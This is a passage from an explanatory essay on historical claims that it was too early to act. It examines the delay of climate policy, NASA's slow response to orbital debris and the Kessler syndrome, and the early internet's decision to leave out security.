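In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that Nierenberg had distorted the committee's findings. They wrote that by 1980 scientists were moving towards a consensus for action, and that the committee's physical scientists saw a serious problem. In their account, Nierenberg's summary favoured the view of the committee's two economists, who expected people to adapt.

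Nierenberg and colleagues replied using the committee's minutes and letters. Two of them are the chairman's children, so they had a personal interest in the dispute, but their documents are good evidence. A staff member, Jesse Ausubel, wrote most of the summary. All members endorsed it, and the committee's executive secretary recalled no explicit objection. Nearly all the outside reviewers found it balanced. One dissenter, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained of a "let's cool it" attitude, while another dissenter thought the committee should have done more to calm people down.

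The family seems to be right on the main point. JASON, the Villach scientists and Schelling's panel had all advised against major action before *Changing Climate* appeared, so Nierenberg did not have to overturn a consensus to give the same advice. The historians have a better case about emphasis. The committee wrote, "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined," but readers who wanted reassurance could easily find it in the report. Henry Shaw of Exxon soon cited the report as evidence that "society has sufficient time to technologically adapt".

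### From doubts about science to the timing of cuts

In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published its first report. A year later a National Academy of Sciences (NAS) panel judged that the United States could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 10 to 40 per cent at low cost. Science News (1991) used the headline "NAS: Act Now to Reduce Global Warming". In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where serious or irreversible harm threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures (European Environment Agency, *More or less precaution?*). The declaration left room to argue about which measures were cost-effective.

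Some leaders kept asking for more time. Lee Raymond, who ran Exxon, told an oil congress in Beijing in October 1997 that temperatures in the middle of the next century would hardly depend on "whether policies are enacted now or 20 years from now". In March 2001 President George W. Bush cited "the incomplete state of scientific knowledge" when explaining his opposition to limits on CO₂ from power plants. That year the National Academies told the White House that they generally agreed with the IPCC about human influence on the climate. They also described estimates of future warming as tentative and warned that narrowing the range would take major scientific advances, so a precise estimate was unlikely to come soon.

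The best economic argument for delay did not depend on doubting the science. Tom Wigley, Richard Richels and Jae Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, started from a fixed limit on CO₂ and asked when the cuts should come. Different emission paths can reach the same limit, and the authors gave reasons to prefer one that starts slowly:

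- Power stations and factories last for decades, so replacing them as they wear out is cheaper than closing them early.
- Clean technology will probably get cheaper.
- Money invested elsewhere in the meantime earns a return that can help to pay for later cuts.
- Natural processes have longer to absorb CO₂ emitted early.

For a limit of 550 parts per million (ppm), about twice the preindustrial level, emissions could follow their usual path until the early 2010s and then fall below it. Wigley and his co-authors warned against reading this as advice to do nothing, because the later cuts would be steep and would require developing the technology and no longer building long-lived coal plants.

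William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale who had also served on Nierenberg's committee, compared the cost of cutting emissions with the damage this would prevent. He recommended a "climate-policy ramp", with modest cuts at first and deep cuts later. In *A Question of Balance* (2008) the best carbon price began at about 7 dollars per ton of CO₂ in 2005 and rose to roughly 25 dollars by 2050. The recommended pace depends heavily on how much an economist discounts future damage. At 4 per cent a year, 100 dollars of damage a century from now counts as about 2 dollars today. At 1.4 per cent, the rate in Nicholas Stern's 2006 review for the British government, it counts as about 25 dollars, which justifies much faster cuts.

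Michael Grubb and other critics made two further objections. First, technology gets cheaper largely because people build and use it, so costs may not fall if everyone waits. Second, nobody in 1996 knew what the limit should be. Minh Ha-Duong, Grubb and Jean-Charles Hourcade (1997) showed that when the right limit is uncertain and energy systems are slow to change, early cuts are worth more because they keep a stricter limit achievable.

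### What waiting is worth

A simple example shows when waiting is the better choice. Suppose a programme of emissions cuts costs 60, whether it starts now or in ten years. There is a 50% chance that the danger is serious and the programme prevents 140 of damage, and a 50% chance that it prevents none. In ten years everyone will know which is true.

Acting now costs 60 and prevents 70 of damage on average, for a gain of 10. Waiting raises the average gain to 40. Half the time the danger turns out to be serious and the programme gains 140 − 60 = 80, and the other half of the time nobody spends anything. By this reckoning, a programme that looks worthwhile today is still worth postponing.

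This result assumes that ten years of delay do no harm. Suppose instead that, if the danger is serious, 80 of the 140 becomes unavoidable during the wait. The later programme then prevents only 60 and costs 60, so waiting gains nothing and acting now is better by 10. In this example, acting now is better whenever the unavoidable part exceeds 60.

There may also be a cheaper first step. Suppose that spending 10 now, on top of any later programme, would reduce the unavoidable damage from 80 to 30:

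| Choice | Average gain if waiting does no lasting harm | Average gain if waiting makes 80 unavoidable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Full programme now | 10 | 10 |
| Wait ten years | 40 | 0 |
| Small step now, then decide | 30 | 15 |

The small step is never the worst choice, and it is the best one when waiting does lasting harm. People miss options like this when they debate only whether to act or wait.

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out the general principle in 1974. Arrow and Fisher considered a piece of wild land that someone may develop. Development is permanent, but the owner can leave the land alone and develop it later. If people will later learn what the land is worth, a planner who simply compares today's average values will develop too readily. In symbols, if A and B are the uncertain values of two options, then

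E[max(A, B)] ≥ max(E[A], E[B]).

The left side is the average result of choosing after learning the truth, and the right side is the best average result of committing now. A planner who takes an irreversible step gives up the difference, even if they don't particularly dislike risk.

This theorem can support either side of the climate debate. Much of the CO₂ people emit stays in the air for centuries, which is a reason not to emit it before knowing how much damage it will do. But money spent on a wind farm is also hard to recover, as the economist Charles Kolstad pointed out in 1996, which is a reason not to build one too soon. The second loss is much smaller, because an unnecessary wind farm still produces electricity and wears out in about thirty years, while a melted ice sheet would take thousands of years to regrow. So the theorem supports early cuts more strongly as the possible damage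 gets larger and longer-lasting, and Schelling's panel could ignore it only if knowledge really was advancing faster than the problem.

### How the forecasts did

Early forecasts of warming were good. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Zeke Hausfather, Henri Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007 with later temperatures and found that ten matched. A climate model can be right about the physics but start from a wrong guess about future emissions, so the paper also checked whether each projection had the right amount of warming for a given change in greenhouse gases and other influences. Fourteen of the 17 did. James Hansen's well-known 1988 projection overestimated warming mainly because it assumed higher emissions of greenhouse gases other than carbon dioxide than actually occurred. Those emissions were lower partly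 because of the ozone treaty.

Nicholls (2019) calls the Charney report "an exemplar of good science", and a rough calculation supports this. CO₂ rose from about 337 ppm in 1979 to about 427 ppm in 2025. At 3°C of warming per doubling of CO₂, that increase would eventually cause 3 × log₂(427/337), or about 1.0°C, of warming. The Earth has warmed by roughly 0.9°C since 1979. The agreement is partly luck, because the calculation omits both the warming from other greenhouse gases and the delay caused by the oceans.

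Scientists learned much less about the sensitivity itself. Charney's range was 1.5 to 4.5°C. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and did not narrow it until 2021, when its likely range became 2.5 to 4°C. *Why Is Climate Sensitivity So Unpredictable?* (Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker, 2007) explains why progress was so slow. Without feedbacks, doubled CO₂ would warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. That warming changes clouds, water vapour and ice, which cause further warming. If these feedbacks supply a fraction f of the total warming, the total is 1.2/(1 − f). A value of 0.5 gives 2.4°C, while 0.7 gives 4°C, so a modest disagreement about clouds leads to very different estimates of warming.

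Later evidence also disappointed people who had hoped to avoid emissions cuts. The Academy's 1983 committee thought the lower part of the range more likely, but most of the values scientists have since ruled out are at the bottom. Scientists did settle whether warming was happening. The committee could not yet detect the effect of CO₂ in temperature records, but in 1995 the IPCC reported "a discernible human influence", and the National Academy of Sciences' *Advancing the Science of Climate Change* (2010) concluded that human activities had caused most of the change. Schelling's panel was right that people would learn more, but emissions grew by about 50 per cent or more between 1983 and 2010, faster than people learned what they most needed to know.

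Some scientists in the 1970s predicted global cooling, as people who doubt climate forecasts often point out. The northern hemisphere had cooled slightly since the 1940s, and in 1971 Ichtiaque Rasool and Stephen Schneider calculated that a fourfold increase in airborne particles, which reflect sunlight, might start an ice age. In 1975 *Newsweek* reported the danger and warned that delay would make it harder to cope. Thomas Peterson, William Connolley and John Fleck (2008) reviewed the scientific literature from 1965 to 1979 and found 7 papers that predicted cooling, 44 that predicted warming and 20 that took neither side. Classifying papers involves some judgement, but no reasonable reclassification would produce a consensus on cooling. It was still sensible to wait before acting on cooling, since further research soon showed that warming was the more likely danger.

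### What oil companies predicted in private

*Assessing ExxonMobil's Global Warming Projections* (Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes, 2023) collected the forecasts that Exxon's own climate scientists made or reported between 1977 and 2003. Depending on the test, 63 to 83 per cent of the forecasts accurately predicted later warming. On average, they projected warming of 0.20 ± 0.04°C per decade, which is about what happened. The company's scientists also rejected the idea of a coming ice age and expected human-caused warming to become detectable around 2000.

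Exxon's scientists published some of this work in journals, and their forecasts were about as good as those of academics, so the company did not have an answer that outside scientists lacked. But executives such as Raymond publicly stressed doubts that the company's own scientists had largely resolved. Oreskes is a long-standing critic of the company, though anyone can compare the old forecasts with the temperature record.

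Other firms had similar information. In an internal report, Shell (1988) expected CO₂ to double by the third quarter of the 21st century, with 1.3 to 3.3°C of warming. It also warned that by the time anyone could detect the warming, it might be too late for effective countermeasures. In 1995 an adviser to the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group that campaigned against binding limits, wrote in a draft for members that the scientific basis of the greenhouse effect was "well established and cannot be denied".

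### The arithmetic of delay

Peak warming depends mostly on the total CO₂ that people ever emit, so each temperature limit leaves a remaining carbon budget. Call the budget B and current yearly emissions E. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero over T years, a graph of them is a triangle with area ½ × E × T. Setting this equal to B gives

T = 2B/E.

If emissions stay at E for one more year, the budget falls to B − E, and the time left for the decline becomes 2(B − E)/E, which is T − 2. Each year of constant emissions therefore shortens that time by two years. One of those years has passed, and the other is lost because emissions must now reach zero a year sooner.

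*Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Pierre Friedlingstein and colleagues, 2025) puts emissions at about 42 billion tonnes of CO₂ in 2025. The table uses its carbon budgets from the start of 2026, each of which gives a 50% chance of staying below the limit.

| Limit | Budget (billion tonnes) | Years to reach zero, starting in 2026 | Years to reach zero after ten more years at the 2025 level |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
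| 1.5°C | 170 | 8 | none, budget spent |
| 1.7°C | 525 | 25 | 5 |
| 2°C | 1,055 | 50 | 30 |

Staying within the 2°C limit requires annual emissions to fall by about 0.8 billion tonnes each year if cuts start at once, or by 1.4 billion if they start after a ten-year delay. The budgets could be off by hundreds of billions of tonnes, partly because methane and other gases also affect warming, so the 1.5°C row is especially uncertain.

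By the same formula, a straight-line decline starting in 1990 could have taken about a century. People emitted about 1,250 billion tonnes of CO₂ from 1990 to 2025. Adding that to the remaining 1.5°C budget gives roughly 1,420 billion tonnes at the start of 1990, when yearly emissions were about 28 billion. Each year of waiting shortened the time available by more than two years because emissions kept rising. A worldwide decline from 1990 was never likely, since nobody had then agreed on a 1.5°C limit and poorer countries needed more energy. But even a slow start in rich countries would have saved a good deal of the budget.

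### Scoring the claim

The claims of 1979 to 1983 were partly right. Drastic cuts would have been very expensive, and the United States had few good alternatives to fossil fuels apart from nuclear power, which was in trouble. Seidel told Gizmodo that the EPA report did not mention wind. But Schelling's panel was wrong to expect learning to outpace emissions, and most of the reports that advised waiting did not say what evidence would be enough to justify acting. The Reagan administration also made a mistake by cutting research while waiting.

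Raymond's claim in 1997 and Bush's in 2001 were wrong. By then the IPCC had detected human influence on the climate, early forecasts were proving fairly accurate, and cheap measures were available. Human activity had warmed the Earth by about 1.4°C by 2025, and the delay has made every limit governments now discuss harder to meet.

The economists' case for a gradual start was also partly right. Clean technology did get cheaper, and the cost of solar power fell by about 85 per cent in the 2010s, but largely because Germany, China and other countries paid to build it early. In 2015 governments agreed to hold warming well below 2°C, a stricter limit than the 550 ppm that Wigley and his co-authors had used as an example. Nordhaus's ramp also required a carbon price from the beginning, which most of the world did not adopt.

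## Treating orbital debris as a distant danger

Orbital debris is everything in Earth orbit that no longer works, from dead satellites and spent rocket stages to flecks of paint. In the 1970s most NASA officials thought it was a minor or distant problem. They were right that a serious collision was a long way off, since the first accidental collision between two whole satellites was in 2009. But much of the debris stays in orbit for centuries, and one of the best remedies cost almost nothing.

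Few officials wrote that it was too early to study debris. They mostly expressed the view by withholding money. Much of the evidence for this comes from Donald Kessler, the NASA scientist whose work went unfunded, and he admits in *A Partial History of Orbital Debris* (1993) that his account is neither complete nor unbiased.

### What people believed about space

Kessler writes that the public and senior officials commonly believed that space was infinite and cleaned itself, and that objects in orbit stayed in one piece and floated gently past one another. He says they also commonly believed that NORAD, the North American military command that catalogues satellites, was tracking every man-made object.

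The belief that space clears itself of debris is partly true. At 400 to 500 km, thin air slows debris, and most of it burns up within a few years. But Mark Matney, a NASA debris specialist, told the journalist Jon Kelvey that this takes decades at 600 km, centuries at 800 or 900 km and millennia at 1,000 km. The size of space also gives little protection, because satellites are concentrated in a few useful bands and cross one another's paths at around 10 km a second.

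The belief that tracking caught nearly all debris did the most harm to research. In a 1967 study for the Apollo programme, NASA described fragments too small to track as an "insignificant increase" in the total, which engineers could ignore. Small fragments later turned out to be the main hazard. In 1974 a group at NASA's Langley centre predicted an untracked population, but estimated that there were only two and a half times as many millimetre-sized pieces as catalogued objects. A programming error further lowered the group's estimate of the collision risk. By 1976 headquarters had stopped funding the group.

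NASA also had some reason to distrust warnings about objects hitting spacecraft. Sensors on early satellites had overcounted meteoroids, which are natural bits of rock and dust, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. By 1967 scientists had traced the error to temperature changes that set off the sensors, and most spacecraft turned out to need little or no extra shielding. NASA then broke up its meteoroid groups. This was reasonable for meteoroids, but the groups contained the people best equipped to study debris. In October 1970 NASA abolished Kessler's division, just as Kessler had begun to wonder how long it would take for collisions between satellites to create a debris belt like a small asteroid belt.

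### How collisions multiply

Kessler had been calculating how often asteroids collide, and applied the same method to satellites. It treats the objects in a layer of space rather like molecules in a gas. In one second, an object sweeps out a tube as long as its speed relative to the others and as wide as its collision cross-section. The expected number of hits is the number of other objects in that tube:

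hits per second on one object = S × V × A

Here S is the number of objects per cubic kilometre, V is their average relative speed and A is the cross-section. To get the total for N objects, multiply by N and divide by two, since each collision involves two of them. S is itself N divided by the volume U of the layer, so N appears twice:

collisions per second = N² × V × A / 2U

For example, the layer between 900 and 1,000 km up has a volume of about 67 billion cubic kilometres. The table is based on a relative speed of 10 km a second and a cross-section of 4 square metres.

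| Objects in the layer | Yearly chance that a given object is hit | Average time between collisions |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 in 53,000 | 107 years |
| 2,000 | 1 in 27,000 | 27 years |
| 4,000 | 1 in 13,000 | 7 years |

When the number of objects in orbit doubles, each one is twice as likely to be hit, and there are twice as many to hit, so collisions become four times as frequent. Explosions become only twice as frequent, because an old rocket stage can explode whether or not other objects are nearby. If the number of objects keeps growing, collisions must eventually become more frequent than explosions.

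Collisions also produce more objects. At 10 km a second, a fragment can destroy a satellite up to 1,250 times its own mass, so a 0.68 kg fragment can destroy an 850 kg satellite. In *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (2025), Lewis and Kessler examined fragments from four satellites destroyed in orbit and two destroyed in laboratory tests. The median satellite produced 112 pieces large enough to destroy another of the same mass.

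A cascade becomes self-sustaining when, on average, more than one of those pieces destroys another satellite or rocket stage before the air brings it down. With about a hundred pieces, each needs only slightly more than a 1 per cent chance of doing so. Aerospace America's *If the COVID-19 models remind you of the Kessler Syndrome, they should* compares this to an epidemic, in which each infected person passes the virus to several others. The main difference is that a debris cascade is slower, since a fragment may orbit for decades before it hits anything.

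### The 1978 paper

In 1976 NASA was considering huge solar power stations in orbit, and asked Kessler to study their environmental effects. Kessler soon concluded that debris threatened all spacecraft, and wrote a paper on it with Burton Cour-Palais, a colleague from the old meteoroid group. *Collision Frequency of Artificial Satellites* came out in June 1978. Kessler later told Aerospace America that they had published it without management's permission.

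The 1978 paper used a simple model. *The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, Johnson and colleagues, 2010) explains that it used a random sample of 125 objects to represent a catalogue of 3,866, with an average cross-section of 4 square metres. The 1978 paper put the chance of a catastrophic collision, one that breaks up a whole satellite or rocket stage, at 0.013 a year, or about one collision every 77 years. Because the catalogue was growing, it predicted that collisions would become an important source of debris around 2000, and that fragments too small to track would then be a greater hazard than meteoroids. After that, it predicted, debris would increase exponentially even if no more objects went up than came down.

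According to the paper, the only way to prevent this growth was to leave far fewer dead satellites and rocket stages in orbit. John Gabbard, who worked at NORAD and kept an unofficial record of break-ups in orbit, named the predicted cascade the Kessler syndrome.

### A tenth of one person's time

NASA abolished Kessler's division a second time just after the two men submitted the paper. In December 1977 the director of the Johnson Space Center agreed that Kessler could spend 10 to 20 per cent of his working time on debris, but Kessler's new boss limited him to 10 per cent.

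Two falling spacecraft helped change this. The Soviet satellite Cosmos 954 came down in 1978, and the American space station Skylab was about to follow, so diplomats and reporters began asking what else was in orbit. In March 1979 the centre's director, Christopher Kraft, heard a briefing and said, "We would be crazy not to continue." NASA headquarters first funded the work that October, with $70,000. Kessler was at first the team's only full-time member.

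Kessler had no access to a computer database, so he checked a random 4 per cent of the catalogue against launch records. By then he had already found that just six launches of the Delta rocket accounted for 20 per cent of the objects in it. The rocket's second stage stayed in orbit with propellant in its tanks and could explode months or years later. Another exploded in January 1981. By March the official in charge of these rockets had asked NASA's Goddard centre to act, and from then on Delta stages burned off their leftover propellant after each mission.

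Japan, which used a similar rocket, made the same fix, which required no new technology or treaty. By 1993, no Delta second stage launched after 1981 had exploded in orbit, and neither had any Japanese upper stage.

A change of procedure in 1979 would have come too late for the stage that exploded in 1981, which had been in orbit for three years by then. The delay probably did more harm with stages launched earlier. Kessler (2009), in *The Kessler Syndrome*, says that 19 explosions of American upper stages had produced 42 per cent of the catalogue. Someone who had counted the fragments a few years sooner could have spotted the pattern and perhaps prevented several of the explosions.

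### The Shuttle window and the 1985 test

Hard evidence of small debris came slowly, and some of it came by accident. Herbert Zook, a NASA scientist, was measuring meteoroid impacts from craters in the windows of an Apollo spacecraft that had spent 84 days at Skylab. Critics doubted the method, so Zook analysed the craters chemically and was embarrassed to find that half of them were lined with aluminium, which meteoroids do not leave behind.

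In June 1983 the Space Shuttle returned with a 4 mm wide crater in a window, and engineers had to replace the window. Melted titanium at the bottom of the crater proved that a man-made object had caused it. The particle was only about 0.2 mm across, but this was the first proof that debris had damaged a working spacecraft.

In November 1984 Kessler and others briefed Edward Aldridge, Under Secretary of the Air Force, who seemed not to follow the theory. Kessler then took the damaged piece of Shuttle window out of a pocket, and Aldridge remarked that "one person's data point is worth a thousand people's speculation". The crater showed that something far too small for NORAD to track could force NASA to replace a Shuttle window, though a single crater gave no indication of when satellites would start colliding.

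The Air Force still went ahead with an anti-satellite weapon test in September 1985, destroying an old 850 kg satellite. NASA had predicted from its models that the fragments would force the planned space station to carry extra shielding, and had suggested a target in a lower orbit. The prediction proved too pessimistic because the station was late and unusually high solar activity around 1990 swelled the upper atmosphere, which brought the debris down sooner. All 285 catalogued fragments fell within about 15 years.

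After the test, an airborne telescope detected only two fragments while a radar detected hundreds, so NASA scientists worked out that the fragments must be dark. They realised that the objects in earlier telescope surveys were larger than previously thought, and that the space station's designers had been underestimating the debris. The station's managers did not update their figures until 1991.

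The US missile defence programme planned the next weapons test, a 1986 collision between two objects, more carefully. General James Abrahamson, who ran the programme, had learned about debris in 1983 when he sat in on a briefing about a failed rocket, and he ordered that all the fragments must come down soon after the collision. Later in 1986 a European Ariane stage exploded, and NASA shared its methods with the European Space Agency (ESA). In February 1988, almost ten years after the paper, President Reagan signed a directive that all US space sectors would seek to minimise new debris.

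### How the forecast did

The catalogue grew by about 300 objects a year until 2009, close to the slowest of the three growth rates in the 1978 paper. Kessler and colleagues could therefore compare the paper's forecast for that rate with what actually happened.

| | Forecast for slow growth | Outcome by 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| First collision between catalogued objects | around 2000 | 1991 |
| Number of collisions | 2 | 4 |
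| Catastrophic collisions | 2 | 1 |
| Main source of small debris | collisions | explosions, paint, rocket exhaust and leaks |

The catastrophic collision happened on 10 February 2009, when Iridium 33, a working communications satellite, hit the dead Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 about 790 km above Earth. They collided at 11.6 km per second and produced more than 2,000 catalogued fragments. The forecast was very good for a model that used 125 objects, though four collisions are too few to test it properly.

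One of its predictions was accurate partly by luck. The amount of small debris in the 1990s was close to what it predicted, but collisions between large objects had not caused it. Kessler and others had since discovered several smaller sources, such as paint flaking off spacecraft and coolant leaking from Soviet nuclear reactors.

In the largest single debris event, in January 2007, China deliberately destroyed one of its old weather satellites at about 860 km, creating more than 3,000 catalogued fragments. The forecast was about accidents, so this event did not confirm it, but it made future accidents more likely. Because the satellite was much higher than the American target in 1985, many of the fragments will stay in orbit for decades or centuries.

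### The count in 2026

According to ESA's annual report (2026), 44,964 known objects were in orbit at the end of 2025. About 17,000 were satellites, working or dead. Better sensors account for some of the increase in known objects since 2009, so the total is a poor measure of how much debris people have added. ESA estimates that another 1.2 million objects are between 1 and 10 cm across, most of them too small to track.

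ESA has confirmed 661 break-ups since the start of the space age. Their frequency seems at first to show that forty years of prevention achieved nothing:

| Break-ups per year | Whole history | Last 20 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| All except deliberate ones | 9.3 | 9.8 |
| Those where half the fragments last over 10 years | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Those where half the fragments last over 25 years | 1.7 | 1.2 |

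But the break-ups that leave long-lasting debris have become about a third less common. The true decline is somewhat larger, because the whole-history figures used for comparison include the last 20 years. Emptying tanks is probably one reason. Others include the move to lower orbits, where fragments fall sooner.

Collisions still cause only about 1 per cent of break-ups. Propulsion faults caused 43 per cent of break-ups in the last ten years, so explosions have remained the larger problem for longer than the 1978 paper predicted. Upper stages of China's Long March 6A rocket broke up in November 2022 and August 2024, both at around 800 km. Break-ups of this general kind produced most of the more than 3,000 fragments added in 2024. The Long March stages failed soon after launch, so burning off propellant at the end of the mission may not be enough to prevent such break-ups.

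In ESA's simulations of the next 200 years, collisions among objects already in low orbit increase the amount of debris even if nobody launches anything again. If current practices continue, collisions increase exponentially, and the overall risk reaches four times the level that ESA considers sustainable. The simulations start from January 2025, and ESA planned to update them later in 2026.

### How fast a cascade would be

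In the 2013 film *Gravity*, a cascade destroys the world's communications satellites in about 90 minutes. Abhishek Tripathi, who directs mission operations at Berkeley's Space Sciences Laboratory, told Kelvey this was "Kessler Syndrome on steroids that defies physics". All seven experts Kelvey interviewed thought a real cascade would take decades or centuries. It also wouldn't trap people on Earth, because a spacecraft bound for deep space passes quickly through the crowded altitudes. Matney expects a "gradual degradation that's going to cost everybody more money".

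Kessler agrees that popular accounts exaggerate, and the 1978 paper never predicted a cascade over days or months. But Kessler has exaggerated too, saying in an interview with Aerospace America that the Earth would end up with a ring like Saturn's. In a 2010 paper, Kessler and three NASA colleagues wrote that this is unlikely in low orbit, because the atmosphere would remove the dust before a ring could form. Kessler also said in the Aerospace America interview that climate change is much more important than debris.

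Specialists disagree about whether the cascade has begun. Matney calls the 2009 collision "the opening move", while Tripathi thinks that it has not started and that only a war in space is likely to start it. NASA's model predicts steady growth in debris overall, with exponential growth at some heights. By 2024 there had been no comparable collision for 15 years, but this is only weak evidence for the more optimistic view. Matney puts the chance of another at about one in ten each year, and at that rate there is about a one in five chance of going 15 years without one.

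Part of the disagreement comes from the word "unstable". In *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (2001), Kessler and Anz-Meador concluded that much of low orbit was already unstable, meaning that the amount of debris would rise to a higher level even if no one added any more. That level may be tolerable. In a "runaway" region, the amount would keep growing for as long as operators replaced every satellite they lost. Lewis and Kessler found in 2025 that nearly every altitude between 520 and 1,000 km had passed the runaway threshold. But passing a threshold does not show how fast debris will grow, and Kessler and colleagues wrote in 2010 that it does not necessarily call for immediate action.

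Crowding in orbit already affects operators. The share of satellites that had to dodge other objects more than ten times a month rose from 0.2 per cent in 2019 to 1.4 per cent by early 2025, according to MIT AeroAstro's *Is low Earth orbit getting too crowded*.

### What the cheap fixes left behind

Emptying a rocket's tanks prevents an explosion but leaves the stage in orbit, where something can still hit it. The 1978 paper had described such collisions as the most important long-term problem, but governments did least about them. Voluntary international guidelines asking operators to clear low orbit within 25 years of a mission's end did not appear until 2002. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission shortened the limit to five years for the satellites it licenses.

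Compliance has improved. Over the last decade, the share of rocket stages that operators steer back into the atmosphere rose from 10 per cent to more than 65 per cent. Large satellites do worse, with only 57 per cent of those above a tonne that ended their missions since 2020 due to come down within 25 years.

Most of the long-term danger in low orbit now comes from abandoned objects, according to ESA's risk index, which combines the chance that an object will break up with the harm its debris would do. Spent rocket stages account for 65 per cent of the danger and dead satellites for another 30. Working satellites, including the big new constellations, account for about 5.

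Kessler and colleagues calculated in 2010 that removing five well-chosen objects from orbit each year would stop the debris catalogue from growing, provided that 90 per cent of new missions disposed of their own hardware. Operators have not met that condition, and launches have increased greatly since, so five is probably too few now. Removal is also difficult because nobody designed the old satellites to be captured. In 2023, while ESA was preparing to test removal on a discarded part of one of its own rockets, a piece of debris hit that part.

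The claim that debris was too distant a danger to study was wrong. The research needed very little money, and within two years of the first grant it led to a change that stopped one of the worst sources of fragments. The claim that expensive measures could wait was partly right, since catastrophic collisions were decades away and nobody in 1978 could have retrieved a dead rocket stage. But operators could have left fewer dead stages at heights where they stay for centuries. Whether it is still too early to pay for removal is unresolved, because models give different predictions of how quickly the amount of debris will grow.

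Waiting for debris to build up before acting would be a mistake. *Averting 'Gravity'* (2026) models a single layer of orbit and finds that the number of fragments stays low for some time after launches pass the sustainable rate, so the launch rate would make a better trigger for action than the fragment count. *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (2026) applies the stability thresholds to 14 existing and planned constellations totaling nearly 1.7 million satellites. Several would exceed the runaway threshold at their intended altitudes, and their owners can still change the designs.

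## Leaving computer security to be added later

Many people who build computer systems have reasoned that they should get a system working first and secure it only if it catches on. Delaying protection seems much safer for computers than for spacecraft, because a programmer can change software at any time, while a dead satellite is almost impossible to repair.

There is a good argument for this. Most new systems fail, and protecting a failure wastes money. Suppose a system has a probability p of catching on, building in security costs c, and adding it later costs R, including any harm in the meantime. Early security is worth buying if

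c < p × R.

If one system in ten catches on, waiting to add security is a mistake only if a retrofit costs more than ten times as much as early protection. But the builder may pay only part of the retrofit cost. If customers bear nine-tenths of it, the company has a reason to wait unless the retrofit costs more than a hundred times as much as early protection.

R also grows as a system spreads. On 1 January 1983 the managers of the ARPANET, the US Defense Department's research network, made every computer on it switch to TCP/IP, the protocols (shared rules for sending data) that the internet still uses. They could do this because the network had only a few hundred computers and one agency in charge. In the 1990s engineers designed IPv6, a new version of part of those protocols, because the internet was running out of addresses. Cerf, in *History of Internet Answers to Questions*, calls its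 introduction "a very long and slow process", and by 2025 only about half of Google's users had it. Billions of devices used the old version, new equipment had to work with both, and nobody could set a date for the change. Compatibility is an even bigger problem for security, because attackers can keep using any insecure message that a computer still accepts.

### What the internet's designers considered

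In 1964, before the ARPANET existed, Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation proposed a national computer network that would encrypt everything. Keyed In's *Edges and Ends* (2022) explains that Baran wanted to encrypt even trivial messages so that a spy could not pick out the important ones. The ARPANET's military funders liked Baran's plan, but the civilians who built the network didn't need encryption and left it out because it added complexity.

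Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn designed the first version of TCP/IP in 1973. From about 1975, Cerf also worked with the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-making and code-breaking agency, on encrypting packets, the small blocks the network divides data into. He describes this work in Freshfields' interview *Turing with Vint and Whit*. Existing military equipment was built for a continuous stream of data, but packets can arrive out of order, so each one needed a marker showing where it belonged. The engineers solved that problem, but delivering the encryption keys was "a nightmare".

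With the methods of the time, two parties needed to share a secret key before they could communicate, and somebody had to deliver it physically. If every pair among n parties has its own key, the number of keys is

n(n − 1)/2.

Giving each pair of the ARPANET's 37 nodes its own key in 1973 would have required 666 keys. Whitfield Diffie was thinking about securing 100 million telephones, which would have required about 5 quadrillion. A central office can reduce the number by issuing keys as people need them, but then everyone has to trust that office.

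In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. Vint Cerf told Freshfields that graduate students did most of the work on the internet, and that he couldn't rely on them to manage keys during exams and term papers. "Why don't we wait," he remembers thinking, since "it was clear we could retrofit that". This is an unusually plain claim that it was too early to address a risk, though Cerf was recalling it in 2023, when he already knew that the internet had succeeded.

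Cerf gave a different emphasis in an earlier interview, Scientific American's *The creation of the Internet, privacy, and a geek joke*, calling the missed chance "a sad story" of bad timing. The secure version he designed with the NSA needed classified equipment, and the 1976 paper was still speculative mathematics when he and his colleagues standardised the protocols in 1978. Encryption hardware was also expensive. But the timing was somewhat less tight than he suggested. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) described RSA, a practical public-key system, in 1977, while the final TCP/IP specifications came out in 1981 and the switchover was in 1983. The designers had several years to reserve a place for encryption, even if RSA was too slow for everyday use on most computers of the time.

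The NSA's secrecy was part of the problem from the start. Diffie recalls that Larry Roberts, who funded the ARPANET, asked the agency for help with security in 1972. The NSA wanted to do only classified research, and Roberts's office wanted to fund only open research. One early protocol designer later repeated hearsay that the NSA had warned the Defense Department against putting security into TCP/IP at all.

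The Defense Department was developing an encrypted network alongside the open ARPANET. Design work began in 1973, and the encryption system was running by 1976. In 1983 the military moved its computers off the ARPANET onto its own networks. The historian Bradley Fidler told Xconomy, in *What ARPANET’s History Can Teach Us About Cybersecurity*, that the common story that the designers ignored security because everyone on the network knew everyone else is "not wrong, but it's incomplete". So some people did think security was urgent and got it, but their system depended on a central organisation to hand out keys, which suits an army much better than a network that anyone can join.

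*The Design Philosophy of the DARPA Internet Protocols*, a 1988 paper by David Clark, lists one main goal for the Internet's design and seven lesser ones, such as surviving the loss of equipment and connecting many kinds of network. Security is not among them. Clark, an MIT computer scientist who helped lead the design, later told The Washington Post that the designers knew there were untrustworthy people but thought they could keep them out. Alex McKenzie, an engineer who worked on the ARPANET, told Xconomy that his team thought it was building a prototype, and that "surely, another one would come along later".

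Some opposition to security had nothing to do with timing. Peter Denning, a computer scientist, remembers a January 1972 meeting where people discussed a kind of caller ID for the network. Most of those present rejected it because they thought users had a right to be anonymous, so they would presumably have opposed it however mature the network was.

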